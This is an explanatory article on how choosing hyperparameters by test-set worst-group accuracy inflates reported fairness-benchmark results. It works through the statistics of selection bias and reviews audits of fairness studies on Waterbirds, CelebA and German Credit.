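# Selecting hyperparameters by test-set worst-group accuracy in fairness benchmarks: optimistic bias, fair baselines and reporting practice

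## What is worst-group accuracy, and how is a model chosen by it?

A fairness benchmark is a dataset and a scoring rule for checking whether a machine-learning model works as well for some kinds of people or cases as for others. Many of these benchmarks are usually scored by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever group in the evaluation data it classifies least accurately. A high average can hide poor accuracy on one group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way to tell blond celebrities from dark-haired ones. It was right on 94.8% of test photographs overall, but on only 41.1% of those in its worst group.

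Researchers usually train dozens of models with different settings for such a benchmark and publish the score of one. The data they use to pick that model matters, because a model picked for doing best on the test data will usually do somewhat worse on new cases.

### Groups and the lowest accuracy among them

A group is a subset of the data on which researchers measure accuracy separately. An attribute alone can define it (men, women), or an attribute combined with the class label, meaning the correct answer (blond men, blond women, non-blond men, non-blond women). For a model $f$ and a set of groups $G$, worst-group accuracy is

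$$\min_{g \in G} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big),$$

the chance of a correct answer in whichever group has the lowest. Some papers use the mirror image, worst-group error, which is one minus this number.

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how researchers define the groups. The CelebA test set has 7,715 men, of whom 180 are blond. A model that labels every man "not blond" scores 97.7% on men and 0% on blond men. Worst-group accuracy computed over two groups (men and women) is therefore not comparable to worst-group accuracy computed over four (each sex split by hair color).

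Worst-group accuracy is closely tied to max-min fairness, the view that the better system is the one whose worst-served group does best. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, define max-min fairness as minimizing the largest expected loss across demographic groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, note that maximizing worst-group performance is the same objective when a demographic attribute alone defines the groups. When the class label also defines them, the same idea applies to finer groups.

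Other fairness scores measure gaps between groups. Demographic parity requires a model to give each answer at the same rate in every demographic group, whatever the correct answers are. Equalized odds requires those rates to match among people with the same correct answer, so that true-positive and false-positive rates are equal across groups. A model can close either gap by getting worse for the group it served well, which does not raise worst-group accuracy. But that score does not measure the gap between groups, so a model with 80% accuracy on both of two groups is rated the same as a model with 80% on one and 99% on the other.

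### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image benchmarks appear in nearly every paper on the subject. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the usual task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model can do fairly well by treating sex as a clue to hair colour. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that helps on most of the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

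Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built Waterbirds with the same flaw. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appears on the matching background, so a model that uses only the background classifies most training images correctly but mislabels a gull in a forest.

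| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

These counts come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives the same training and validation figures, which shows that both benchmarks are still in use.

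The validation and test columns for Waterbirds differ sharply from the training column because Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in those sets. Otherwise the rare groups would have been too small to measure. They could do this because they were creating the images themselves. CelebA consists of existing photographs, so blond men can't be added in the same way. Its test set has 180 of them, and each accounts for more than half a percentage point of the group's accuracy. For their own method, Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation from sampling alone at 2.3 points on CelebA and 1.1 on Waterbirds. Because the Waterbirds test set is rebalanced, they compute its "average accuracy" by weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set, and later papers often do the same.

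A widely read table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), mislabels the bird groups. It lists the 56 rare training images as landbirds on water and the 3,498 common ones as waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land. The table gives the four counts correctly but swaps "landbirds" with "waterbirds" and "land" with "water". Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) make the same swap in the text of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

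The smallest group is often the worst one, but not always. When Sagawa and colleagues made their method favour small groups too strongly, accuracy on waterbirds on land improved at the expense of accuracy on landbirds on land, the largest group.

### A fairness benchmark without people

Waterbirds has no people in it, but it entered fairness research because a model that relies on the background resembles one that relies on sex or skin colour, and because a background is easy to control. Tan and colleagues include it in their own fairness benchmark as "a pragmatic exception", mainly so that readers can compare results with earlier work, but they advise caution about using it because many methods improve both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, while such gains are harder to get on data about people. For example, retraining a network's last layer raised the lowest group accuracy on Waterbirds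 from 84.2% to 89.1% (with groups defined by background alone), but only from 83.76% to 83.78% on a CelebA task about wavy hair. Some methods did help on some of the six datasets of people, but results on Waterbirds alone don't show that a method does much for fairness.

In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, as well as faults in the background photographs, and released a corrected version of the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) suggests that models that read both images and text, and never trained on the dataset, may make mistakes because the composite images look odd rather than because of a spurious correlation. All the models in that test still did worse where bird and background disagreed.

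Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) give the best defence of the dataset in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They required that ordinary training fail on some of a benchmark's groups, that different methods get different scores, and that the same methods do well on benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA were both among the more valid benchmarks. Even so, methods' scores on the two were only mildly correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, an image benchmark with many more classes. Bell and colleagues tested whether a benchmark measures resistance to spurious correlations, which does not address the objection from Tan and colleagues.

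### The methods that recur

Five training methods turn up again and again in these comparisons. They differ mainly in what they do with group labels.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all training examples. It ignores groups, so the large ones dominate the average. Nearly every paper uses ERM as the baseline.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. It keeps a weight for each group and, during training, shifts weight towards groups with high loss. It needs a group label on every training example.

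*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does not use those labels. It trains an ERM model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. The hope is that the mistakes come mostly from groups where the spurious pattern fails.

Group balancing is cruder. Idrissi and colleagues either discard data until every group is as small as the smallest, or sample so that every group appears equally often in training. On Waterbirds, discarding data leaves 224 of 4,795 images, and a model trained on them still reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on the test set.

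Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces the final layer of a trained ERM network with a new one fitted on a small group-balanced set. Their experiments suggest that the ERM network has already learned to recognise the bird, but that its last layer gives the background too much weight. The balanced set usually comes from the validation data. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) use generated images instead, so that nobody has to label groups, and report worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

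### From many configurations to one number

Training sets a network's weights, but researchers must choose the hyperparameters first. These include the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). Researchers also decide when to stop training. They can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and later choose which copy to use. A configuration is one full set of these choices, including the random seed and the stopping point if researchers select those too.

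The training settings can matter as much as the method. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA for 50 epochs and got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, no better than ERM. They got 88.3% when they stopped after one epoch.

Researchers therefore fit the weights on training data, compare configurations on validation data, and evaluate the chosen configuration on separate test data. DFR departs slightly from this procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues use half of the validation set to choose the strength of a penalty, then refit the last layer on the whole validation set, without using the test set for either step.

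The ERM result for Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues illustrates the procedure. They drew 50 random combinations from three learning rates, five weight decays and seven batch sizes. They trained a network five times on each combination, for 360 epochs, which gave 250 runs and as many as 90,000 checkpoints. They could score each checkpoint by its lowest accuracy across the four groups in the validation set. They selected the combination and stopping point with the highest score, which were a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.001, a batch size of 4, and a stop after about 257 epochs on average. After making this selection, they used the test set to get the number in the results table. The lowest of the four group accuracies on the test set, averaged over the five runs, was 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

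Yang and colleagues follow a similar procedure with one change. They try 16 random settings, pick one on validation data, and then retrain the model with that setting from three random seeds before reporting a score, so that the result doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

The rule for picking the winner can change which configuration wins, yet it is easy to overlook when reading such a table. The scores below are invented, but the group sizes are those of CelebA. In this example, blond men are the worst group for all three configurations.

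| Configuration | Average accuracy, validation | Blond men correct, validation | Blond men correct, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.4% | 84 of 182 (46.2%) | 85 of 180 (47.2%) |
| B | 92.8% | 157 of 182 (86.3%) | 148 of 180 (82.2%) |
| C | 92.1% | 153 of 182 (84.1%) | 153 of 180 (85.0%) |

A researcher who selects by average validation accuracy picks A and reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. This example exaggerates the loss, but real losses can also be large. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models this way, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A researcher who selects by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation data, picks B and reports 82.2%. One who selects by worst-group test accuracy picks C and reports 85.0%.

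There is almost no reason to think C is a better model than B. B got four more blond men right on the validation set, and C got five more right on the test set, so over all 362 photographs B has 305 correct and C has 306. Yet the researcher who picked C on the test set publishes a score 2.8 points higher than the one who picked B on the validation set.

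## Why does reporting the best test score overstate worst-group accuracy?

Configuration C beat B in that example because the 180 blond men in the test set happened to suit it, and a different 180 might have suited B. When a researcher compares many models on one test set and publishes the top score, that score is partly due to this kind of luck, which has a larger effect when the group is small.

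### True accuracy plus sampling error

Suppose a model would classify 80% of all blond men correctly if researchers could photograph every one of them. That is its true accuracy on the group. On any particular sample it will score a little higher or lower. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, split a score into these two parts:

$$\hat a_i = a_i + e_i$$

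Here $a_i$ is the true accuracy of configuration $i$, and $e_i$ is an accident of the particular test set. If nobody used the test set to choose the configuration, $e_i$ is zero on average. Its typical size is the standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy on the worst group and $n$ is the number of test examples in that group. With $p = 0.80$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Thousands of test examples from other groups do nothing to reduce it.

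Suppose a researcher tries $T$ configurations with the same true accuracy and reports the highest score, and for the moment that one group is clearly the worst. The winner is the configuration with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winning score is too high by $SE \times c(T)$ on average, where $c(T)$ is the average value of the largest of $T$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This value is about 1.54 for 10 configurations, 2.04 for 30, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100, so more than half of the bias at 100 configurations is already present at 10.

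With 30 configurations the excess is 4 × 2.04, or about 8 points, so the researcher reports roughly 88% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%. The normal curve slightly overstates the excess because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 7.8 points instead of 8.2.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give the simplest form of this argument. If each measured error rate is as likely to fall below the true one as above it, the chance that the lowest of $K$ independent measurements is too low is $1 - (1/2)^K$, or about 97% for five configurations.

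They also simulated datasets of 40 samples, half from each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample standing in for gene measurements. The numbers were unrelated to the classes, so the true error of any classifier was 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, trains on the rest and scores the held-out part. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for one classifier and 41.7% for the other. In more than a fifth of the datasets, it was more than 20 percentage points too low.

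Forty samples is about the size of a small group in a fairness benchmark. At that size, the larger of the two average biases, 12.2 points, is about one and a half standard errors, which is roughly the bias expected from reporting the best of ten independent attempts.

### Configurations tend to make the same mistakes

Reporting the best test score overstates accuracy most when the errors in the configurations' scores are independent. In practice the errors are correlated, because the researcher scores every configuration on the same photographs, and all of them tend to misclassify a blurred or mislabelled one. If the test set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any configuration beat the others.

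Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. Each error then has a shared part and a private part:

$$e_i = SE\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, z_i\right),$$

where $z_0$ and all the $z_i$ are independent standard normal draws. The shared part $z_0$ averages zero and has no influence on which configuration wins. Only the private parts compete, so

$$\text{expected excess} \approx SE \times c(T) \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

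A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias. In the example above, it falls from about 8 points to about 4.

Researchers can estimate this from how often two configurations disagree. Let $d$ be the share of worst-group images that exactly one of the two classifies correctly. For equally accurate configurations, $SE\sqrt{1-\rho}$ equals $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$. If both have a true accuracy of 80% and their correlation is 0.75, they disagree on 8 in every 100 images.

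Results in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' mistakes in each of two sets of image classifiers. The first set was 66 classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large image benchmark. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The second set was 20 networks from an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. These averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of the images.

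The pattern also appears in models other than image classifiers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports positive correlations between the errors of every pair of models it compared on a dataset of California house prices.

With a correlation of 0.6, the bias in the running example would be about 5 points. But Mania and colleagues measured agreement over whole test sets, and the correlation within a small group may well be different because accuracy there can vary a lot with the training settings. Anyone with the models' predictions can check this.

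### Why average accuracy suffers far less

With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the standard error drops from 4 points to 0.4. The best test score among 30 equally good configurations is then too high by 0.8 points if their errors are independent, and by 0.4 if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. The same search can therefore overstate worst-group accuracy by several points while overstating average accuracy by less than one point.

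The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for a true accuracy of 80% and an error correlation of 0.75. If the errors were independent, every excess would double.

| Examples in the worst group | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 180 (blond men, CelebA) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 642 (waterbirds on land, Waterbirds) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
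| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

### A searched method against a baseline run once

The bias is most misleading when it inflates one method's score more than another's. Suppose a researcher tries 50 configurations of a new method, publishes the best test score, and compares it with a baseline run once. Both methods have a true accuracy of 80% on a worst group of 100 test examples. The baseline's score is right on average, but the new method's is too high, so the paper reports a false improvement that averages 9 points if the configurations' errors are independent and 4.5 points if their correlation is 0.75.

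If a baseline and 50 other candidates are equally good, each is equally likely to get the highest test score. Ignoring ties, the baseline comes top in only one of 51 comparisons on average, so reporting the best score shows a false improvement in the other 50. A larger test set makes the false improvement smaller but no less frequent.

Giving the baseline ten tries substantially narrows the expected gap, to 2.8 points if the errors are independent or 1.4 if their correlation is 0.75, but the new method still scores higher five times in six.

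### The minimum over several groups is too low

So far we have assumed that one group is clearly the worst. When several groups are about equally hard, the lowest measured accuracy tends to come from a group whose test sample happened to be unusually hard. It therefore tends to understate the true worst-group accuracy, even when there is only one model and no selection.

If two groups of 100 test examples each have a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of their two scores averages about 77.7%, which is 0.56 standard errors, or about 2 points, below the true accuracy.

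Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for measures of disparity between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst group. They treated the number of correct answers in each group as a binomial draw, as in the calculations here, and split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. All six measures they tried overstated the disparities, and the overstatement grew as the people were split into more, smaller groups.

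Lum and colleagues show that, on average, the measured variance of the group scores exactly equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%. Sampling alone gives the group scores a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the lowest score would average about 65%. They correct the variance by subtracting the average squared standard error, but they have no equally simple correction for measures that depend on the highest or lowest group.

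Real datasets can have groups just as small. In the Adult dataset, a standard fairness benchmark of US census records from 1994, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 people.

Selection on the test set pushes the other way. Suppose the researcher tries 30 configurations, each with a true accuracy of 80% on both groups of 100, and reports the best of the 30 minima. To win, a configuration now has to be lucky in both groups at once. If $F(m)$ is the chance that one group scores $m$ or less, the chance that both groups of one configuration score above $m$ is $(1-F(m))^2$. The chance that all 30 minima are at or below $m$ is therefore

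$$\left[1-(1-F(m))^2\right]^{30}$$

when errors are independent. The average of this distribution is 84.2%, about 4 points too high. The downward bias has cancelled some of the inflation, but by no means all of it.

| True accuracy 80%, groups of 100 | One run | Best of 30, independent errors | Best of 30, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group clearly the worst | 80.0% | 87.8% | 84.1% |
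| Two equally bad groups | 77.7% | 84.2% | 81.3% |

(The last column uses the normal approximation, and the correlation applies within each group.)

A published worst-group accuracy can be close to correct and still make a comparison badly misleading. The bottom right figure, 81.3%, is only 1.3 points above the true value, but an equally good baseline, run once, would average 77.7%. The false improvement is 3.6 points, not much less than the 4.1 points in the row above. This happens because taking the minimum over groups lowers both methods' scores, while the search raises only one of them.

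### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Real differences between configurations reduce it. Suppose the true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and write $s$ for $SE\sqrt{1-\rho}$, the part of the noise that differs between configurations. The winner's score is then too high by about

$$c(T)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}.$$

For $s$ = 2 points and 30 configurations, the excess is 4.1 points when all configurations are equally good, 2.9 when $\tau$ is 2 points, and 1.3 when $\tau$ is 6. In the last case, the search also finds a configuration whose true accuracy is nearly 12 points above that of the average configuration.

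Fregonara and colleagues saw the effect of such differences when they compared test-set selection with validation selection on the same trained models. On CIFAR-10, the two rules gave the same test score in 48% of runs, almost always because they picked the same configuration, so selecting on the test set gained nothing in those runs. On MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection task, the scores matched in only 13% of runs. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the activity of chemicals from their structure, likewise notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

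Worst-group accuracy often varies widely between configurations. For example, stopping early more than doubled group DRO's score on CelebA. The bias remains despite these large differences, because the poor configurations won't be selected anyway and the real differences among the few near the top may be smaller than the noise.

Seeds and checkpoints add to the number of attempts, although papers seldom count them. Idrissi and colleagues used validation data to choose among as many as 90,000 Waterbirds checkpoints. If they had used the test set and the checkpoints had been independent, $c(T)$ would have been a little over 4. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so the effective number of candidates is far smaller, but still larger than the 50 hyperparameter combinations a reader would count.

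The seed that sets a network's initial weights raises a separate problem. Fregonara and colleagues attribute 16% to 28% of the importance of all the settings they tuned to this seed, compared with 24% to 32% for the learning rate. A lucky seed may produce a network that really is better than others trained in the same way. Its high score is then correct for that network, but anyone who retrains the method with a new seed will probably get a lower score.

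Searching over more hyperparameters can also produce a worse model. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for every input feature. The flexible version could imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never have been worse. But on eight of 13 datasets, it scored better on the tuning criterion and had higher test error. The extra settings had given the search more ways to fit the quirks of a small sample.

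The formula does not cover adaptive search, in which earlier scores guide the next attempt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes this from testing a list of models fixed in advance. With a fixed list, the number of attempts is easy to allow for. But a researcher who looks at the test scores, narrows the range of learning rates and tries again is testing models that already depend on the test set. The paper gives hyperparameter tuning and deciding when to stop training as common examples.

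In theory, adaptive selection can produce much larger errors than testing models fixed in advance. For $k$ fixed models, Mania and colleagues give an error of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, while a simple adaptive strategy, much like combining the models that happened to score well, can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models, the adaptive error is nearly five times as large, ignoring constants. Mania and colleagues argue that the error is much smaller in practice because the models people try are so similar. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores, and they warn that adaptive methods could inflate results more than they observed.

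Dwork and colleagues also devised a way to reuse a held-out set safely. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, shows the researcher only the training score unless it differs clearly from the held-out score, in which case it shows the held-out score with random noise added. This does little for small groups, because with the constants in their theorem, scoring 30 models to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take nearly five million held-out examples. The proof is conservative, but 180 blond men are still far too few.

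Finally, chance can change which group scores worst. Suppose a configuration has a true accuracy of 78% on a small group and 84% on a large one. If it scores 86% on the small group by chance and still scores 84% on the large one, its published worst-group accuracy is 84%, and the large group wrongly appears to be the worst. The large group also limits the inflation, because luck on the small group cannot raise the minimum above 84%. Inflation is therefore greatest when a single small group is far behind the rest.

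### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

Reporting the best test score can inflate every accuracy in a table without changing the order of the methods. If researchers tune every method equally thoroughly, and the scores of each are equally noisy, then all the scores are inflated by the same amount on average, and the expected differences between methods stay the same. Readers could still use the table to choose a method, but the published accuracies would mislead them about whether a model is good enough to deploy.

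Equal search alone doesn't guarantee that the better method gets the higher published score. Suppose two methods each have 30 equally good configurations, and the worst group has 100 test examples. The first method has a true accuracy of 80% on that group, and any two of its configurations disagree on 4% of the examples. The second has a true accuracy of 79%, and any two of its configurations disagree on 16%. The formula predicts published scores of about 82.9% for the first and 84.8% for the second. The worse method scores higher because its test results vary more between configurations.

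Fairness methods may well produce more variable scores than ordinary models. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, tested eight techniques for reducing bias on 13 datasets and measured disparate impact, the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. They rescaled the variability of this ratio within each dataset to make results comparable, and it averaged 0.18 for ordinary models and 0.44 for models with bias reduction built into training. Disparate impact isn't worst-group accuracy, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the same search would inflate the fairness method's score more than the ordinary baseline's.

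Cawley and Talbot showed that unequal bias can make one classifier appear significantly better than others that perform about as well. They compared three similar classifiers on 13 datasets. When they tuned each classifier afresh for every split of the data, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, with no significant difference. They then tuned only the first classifier with a common shortcut, which tunes on five of the splits and uses the median settings for all of them. Its average rank improved to 1.23, significantly better than the other two. Using the shortcut for all three classifiers was still unfair, because on five datasets it favoured the first classifier significantly more than one of its rivals.

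Reused test data only partly explains that result. The shortcut still made the classifier look better than it was in a simulation where no test data leaked into tuning, because the median of five settings is more stable than the single choice a user would have to make. In a second experiment, which is closer to test-set selection, Cawley and Talbot chose only two hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then estimated the error on parts of the same data. The estimate was too low on all 13 datasets, by up to 1.2 points, and the bias was often about as large as the differences between competing classifiers.

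The best case for tolerating test-set selection comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who tuned eight models on each of five benchmarks. When they selected one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, the model overtook a rival it would otherwise have trailed in 18 of the 40 cases. When they selected all the models on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. The top model stayed first on all five. But they scored average accuracy and gave every model exactly 30 configurations, so their result doesn't cover a fairness paper that compares a heavily tuned method with a lightly tuned baseline by their accuracy on a group of 180 people.

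Rankings can also be wrong without any selection on the test set. Suppose two researchers each choose a model using validation data, and the worst group has 100 test examples. The models' true accuracies on that group are 80% and 79%, and their predictions disagree on 8% of it. Neither test score is biased, but the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the worse model scores higher about 36% of the time.

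## Where has selection on test data been found in fairness research?

Nobody appears to have counted how many fairness papers choose their models on test data. The evidence consists of a few individual cases, some of them visible only in code or an appendix.

Some researchers state that they selected hyperparameters on the test set, and others did so without disclosing it. Many papers give no selection rule, which leaves test-set selection possible but unproven. Some researchers build validation data with the same mix of groups as the test set. This is not test-set selection, because no test example influences the choice.

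### An audit that read the code

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) set out to compare published fairness methods under equal conditions. They ran four such methods and four ordinary classifiers on five datasets, ranging from 118 firefighters seeking promotion to about 30,000 people from the Adult census data. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using two-thirds of the records for training and one-third for testing.

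Many fairness methods have a setting that trades accuracy against fairness. Friedler and colleagues automatically tried 21 values of this setting for one method and 11 for another, and reported results tuned for accuracy and for fairness. When describing this search, they don't say which data they used to score the values.

*FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found that the hyperparameter search in Friedler and colleagues' published code scored every candidate on the test set and returned the best one. Friedler and colleagues did not disclose this test-set selection, but nothing suggests that they meant to hide it, since they had released the code.

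Schelter and colleagues also found that the study had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings, which further biased the comparison in favour of the fairness methods.

Neither team measured how much the search inflated the scores, but the formula for correlated errors gives a rough estimate. If 21 settings each had a true accuracy of 80% and an error correlation of 0.75, the highest-scoring one would score about 2 points too high on the 333 test records of German Credit, a credit-risk dataset, and about 0.4 points too high on the 10,000 test records of Adult. Neighbouring settings probably produce nearly the same model, which would make the inflation smaller.

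Selection on test data casts less doubt on the 2018 study's main conclusions than on its individual scores. Friedler and colleagues concluded that no method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset. A search that inflated the fairness methods' scores can't easily explain that result. The study also concluded that fairness scores varied greatly from one random split to the next, a finding that Schelter and colleagues later questioned.

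The audit also found that the code deleted every record with a missing value. The code did not fix the random seeds for splitting the data, so Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the results directly. It also left numerical features unscaled. In their separate experiment on the firefighter data, logistic regression often scored below 50% without rescaling, so an ordinary baseline can look bad for reasons unrelated to fairness.

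### What tuning did on German Credit

Schelter and colleagues suspected that untuned classifiers had caused much of the instability. They tested this on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people with 20 demographic and financial attributes, and defined the groups by sex. They split the data into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, using 16 random seeds.

One study trained logistic regression and decision trees in two versions, one with default settings and one with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. The tuned settings came from 12 combinations for logistic regression and 72 for decision trees. The study then combined each version with several fairness methods. Disparate impact removal edits the input features to make the groups more alike, and reweighing changes how much each training example counts. Two other methods adjust the finished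 predictions. The experiment took 1,344 runs, all scored on test data that was not used for tuning.

In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness scores vary less between runs. For disparate impact, the researchers report both improvements for both classifiers, with either disparate impact removal or reweighing. For gaps in false-negative and false-positive rates, they report them for both classifiers with disparate impact removal, but only for decision trees with reweighing. They present the results as scatter plots and don't quantify either improvement.

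Schelter and colleagues conclude that the instability in the earlier study "might be an artifact" of untuned baselines. Their results support this, but only on one small dataset, and tuning can't remove the noise from testing on 200 people. If half of them were women and a model approved 70% of each sex, the measured gap between the two approval rates would still have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

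The experiment did not use the test set to tune either version of each classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of tuning the baseline. Measuring how much Friedler and colleagues' search gained from the test data would have required a third version, tuned on the test set.

Schelter and colleagues designed their software, FairPrep, to prevent selection on test data. It trains the candidate models, shows the user each candidate's training and validation scores, and applies only the chosen model to the test set, which the user cannot access.

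Friedler and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their code, *fairness-comparison*, was last updated in December 2022, three years after the audit, according to the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms. The directory entry doesn't show whether that update changed the search.

### Benchmarks that come without suitable validation data

Researchers who work on debiasing train models to ignore spurious correlations and usually test them on data where those correlations are absent or reversed. If the benchmark has no validation data of that kind, they can check whether a hyperparameter setting works only by using the test set.

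Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) faced this problem and acknowledged it in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a simple model that uses only the shortcut, such as guessing an answer from the type of question. They then train the main model in combination with it, so that the main model has little to gain from learning the shortcut again. In one version, the main model can learn to ignore the simple one. Another version, Learned-Mixin +H, adds a penalty to discourage this, and researchers have to choose the penalty's strength.

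None of the datasets Clark and colleagues used had a development (validation) set with a shift like the one in the test set. They therefore chose the strength for Learned-Mixin +H on the test set, as two earlier papers had done, and called this "an important caveat" to that version's results. They did no further tuning of the main models and did not stop training early, so a reader can discount the Learned-Mixin +H results and still use the others.

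Clark and colleagues distinguish their work from fairness research, where the aim is often to remove all trace of an attribute such as gender. The shortcuts they study involve words and question types, which a model needs for the task. But a fairness researcher without group labels on the validation data is in much the same position as they are.

VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about pictures. The most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is tennis in the training data and skiing in the test data. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all methods evaluated on VQA-CP use the test set for model selection, because the benchmark has no official validation set. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how common the practice is, but it covers only one benchmark, which does not measure fairness between groups of people.

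*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes a related problem with how researchers check that a debiased model still works on ordinary data. They often retrain it on the ordinary version of the dataset first, so the ordinary and out-of-distribution scores they publish come from two different models. These scores don't show whether a single model can do well on both kinds of data.

### Papers that give no selection rule

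Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, looked up how hyperparameters and checkpoints were chosen in four earlier papers. Three of the four papers included tests of their method on photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious attribute.

| Method | Datasets | Selection rule found by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReBias | Colored MNIST, ImageNet | Not specified |
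| LfF | Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, CelebA, BAR | Not specified |
| DisEnt | Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, BFFHQ | Not specified |
| EnD | Colored MNIST, CelebA | Validation data rebalanced to resemble the test set |

The omission matters because the obvious rule, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on a random slice of the training data, tends to pick one that does poorly on a balanced test set. If a paper reports a high test score but no selection rule, the researchers may have used a good rule without describing it, or they may have used the test set to choose the model. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers have raised the same suspicion about domain generalisation, the study of models that must work on new kinds of data.

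EnD avoided the problem by using a validation set with equal numbers of examples that fit and break the spurious pattern, much as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds. This requires someone to label which examples break the pattern, and it leaves fewer of these rare examples for training.

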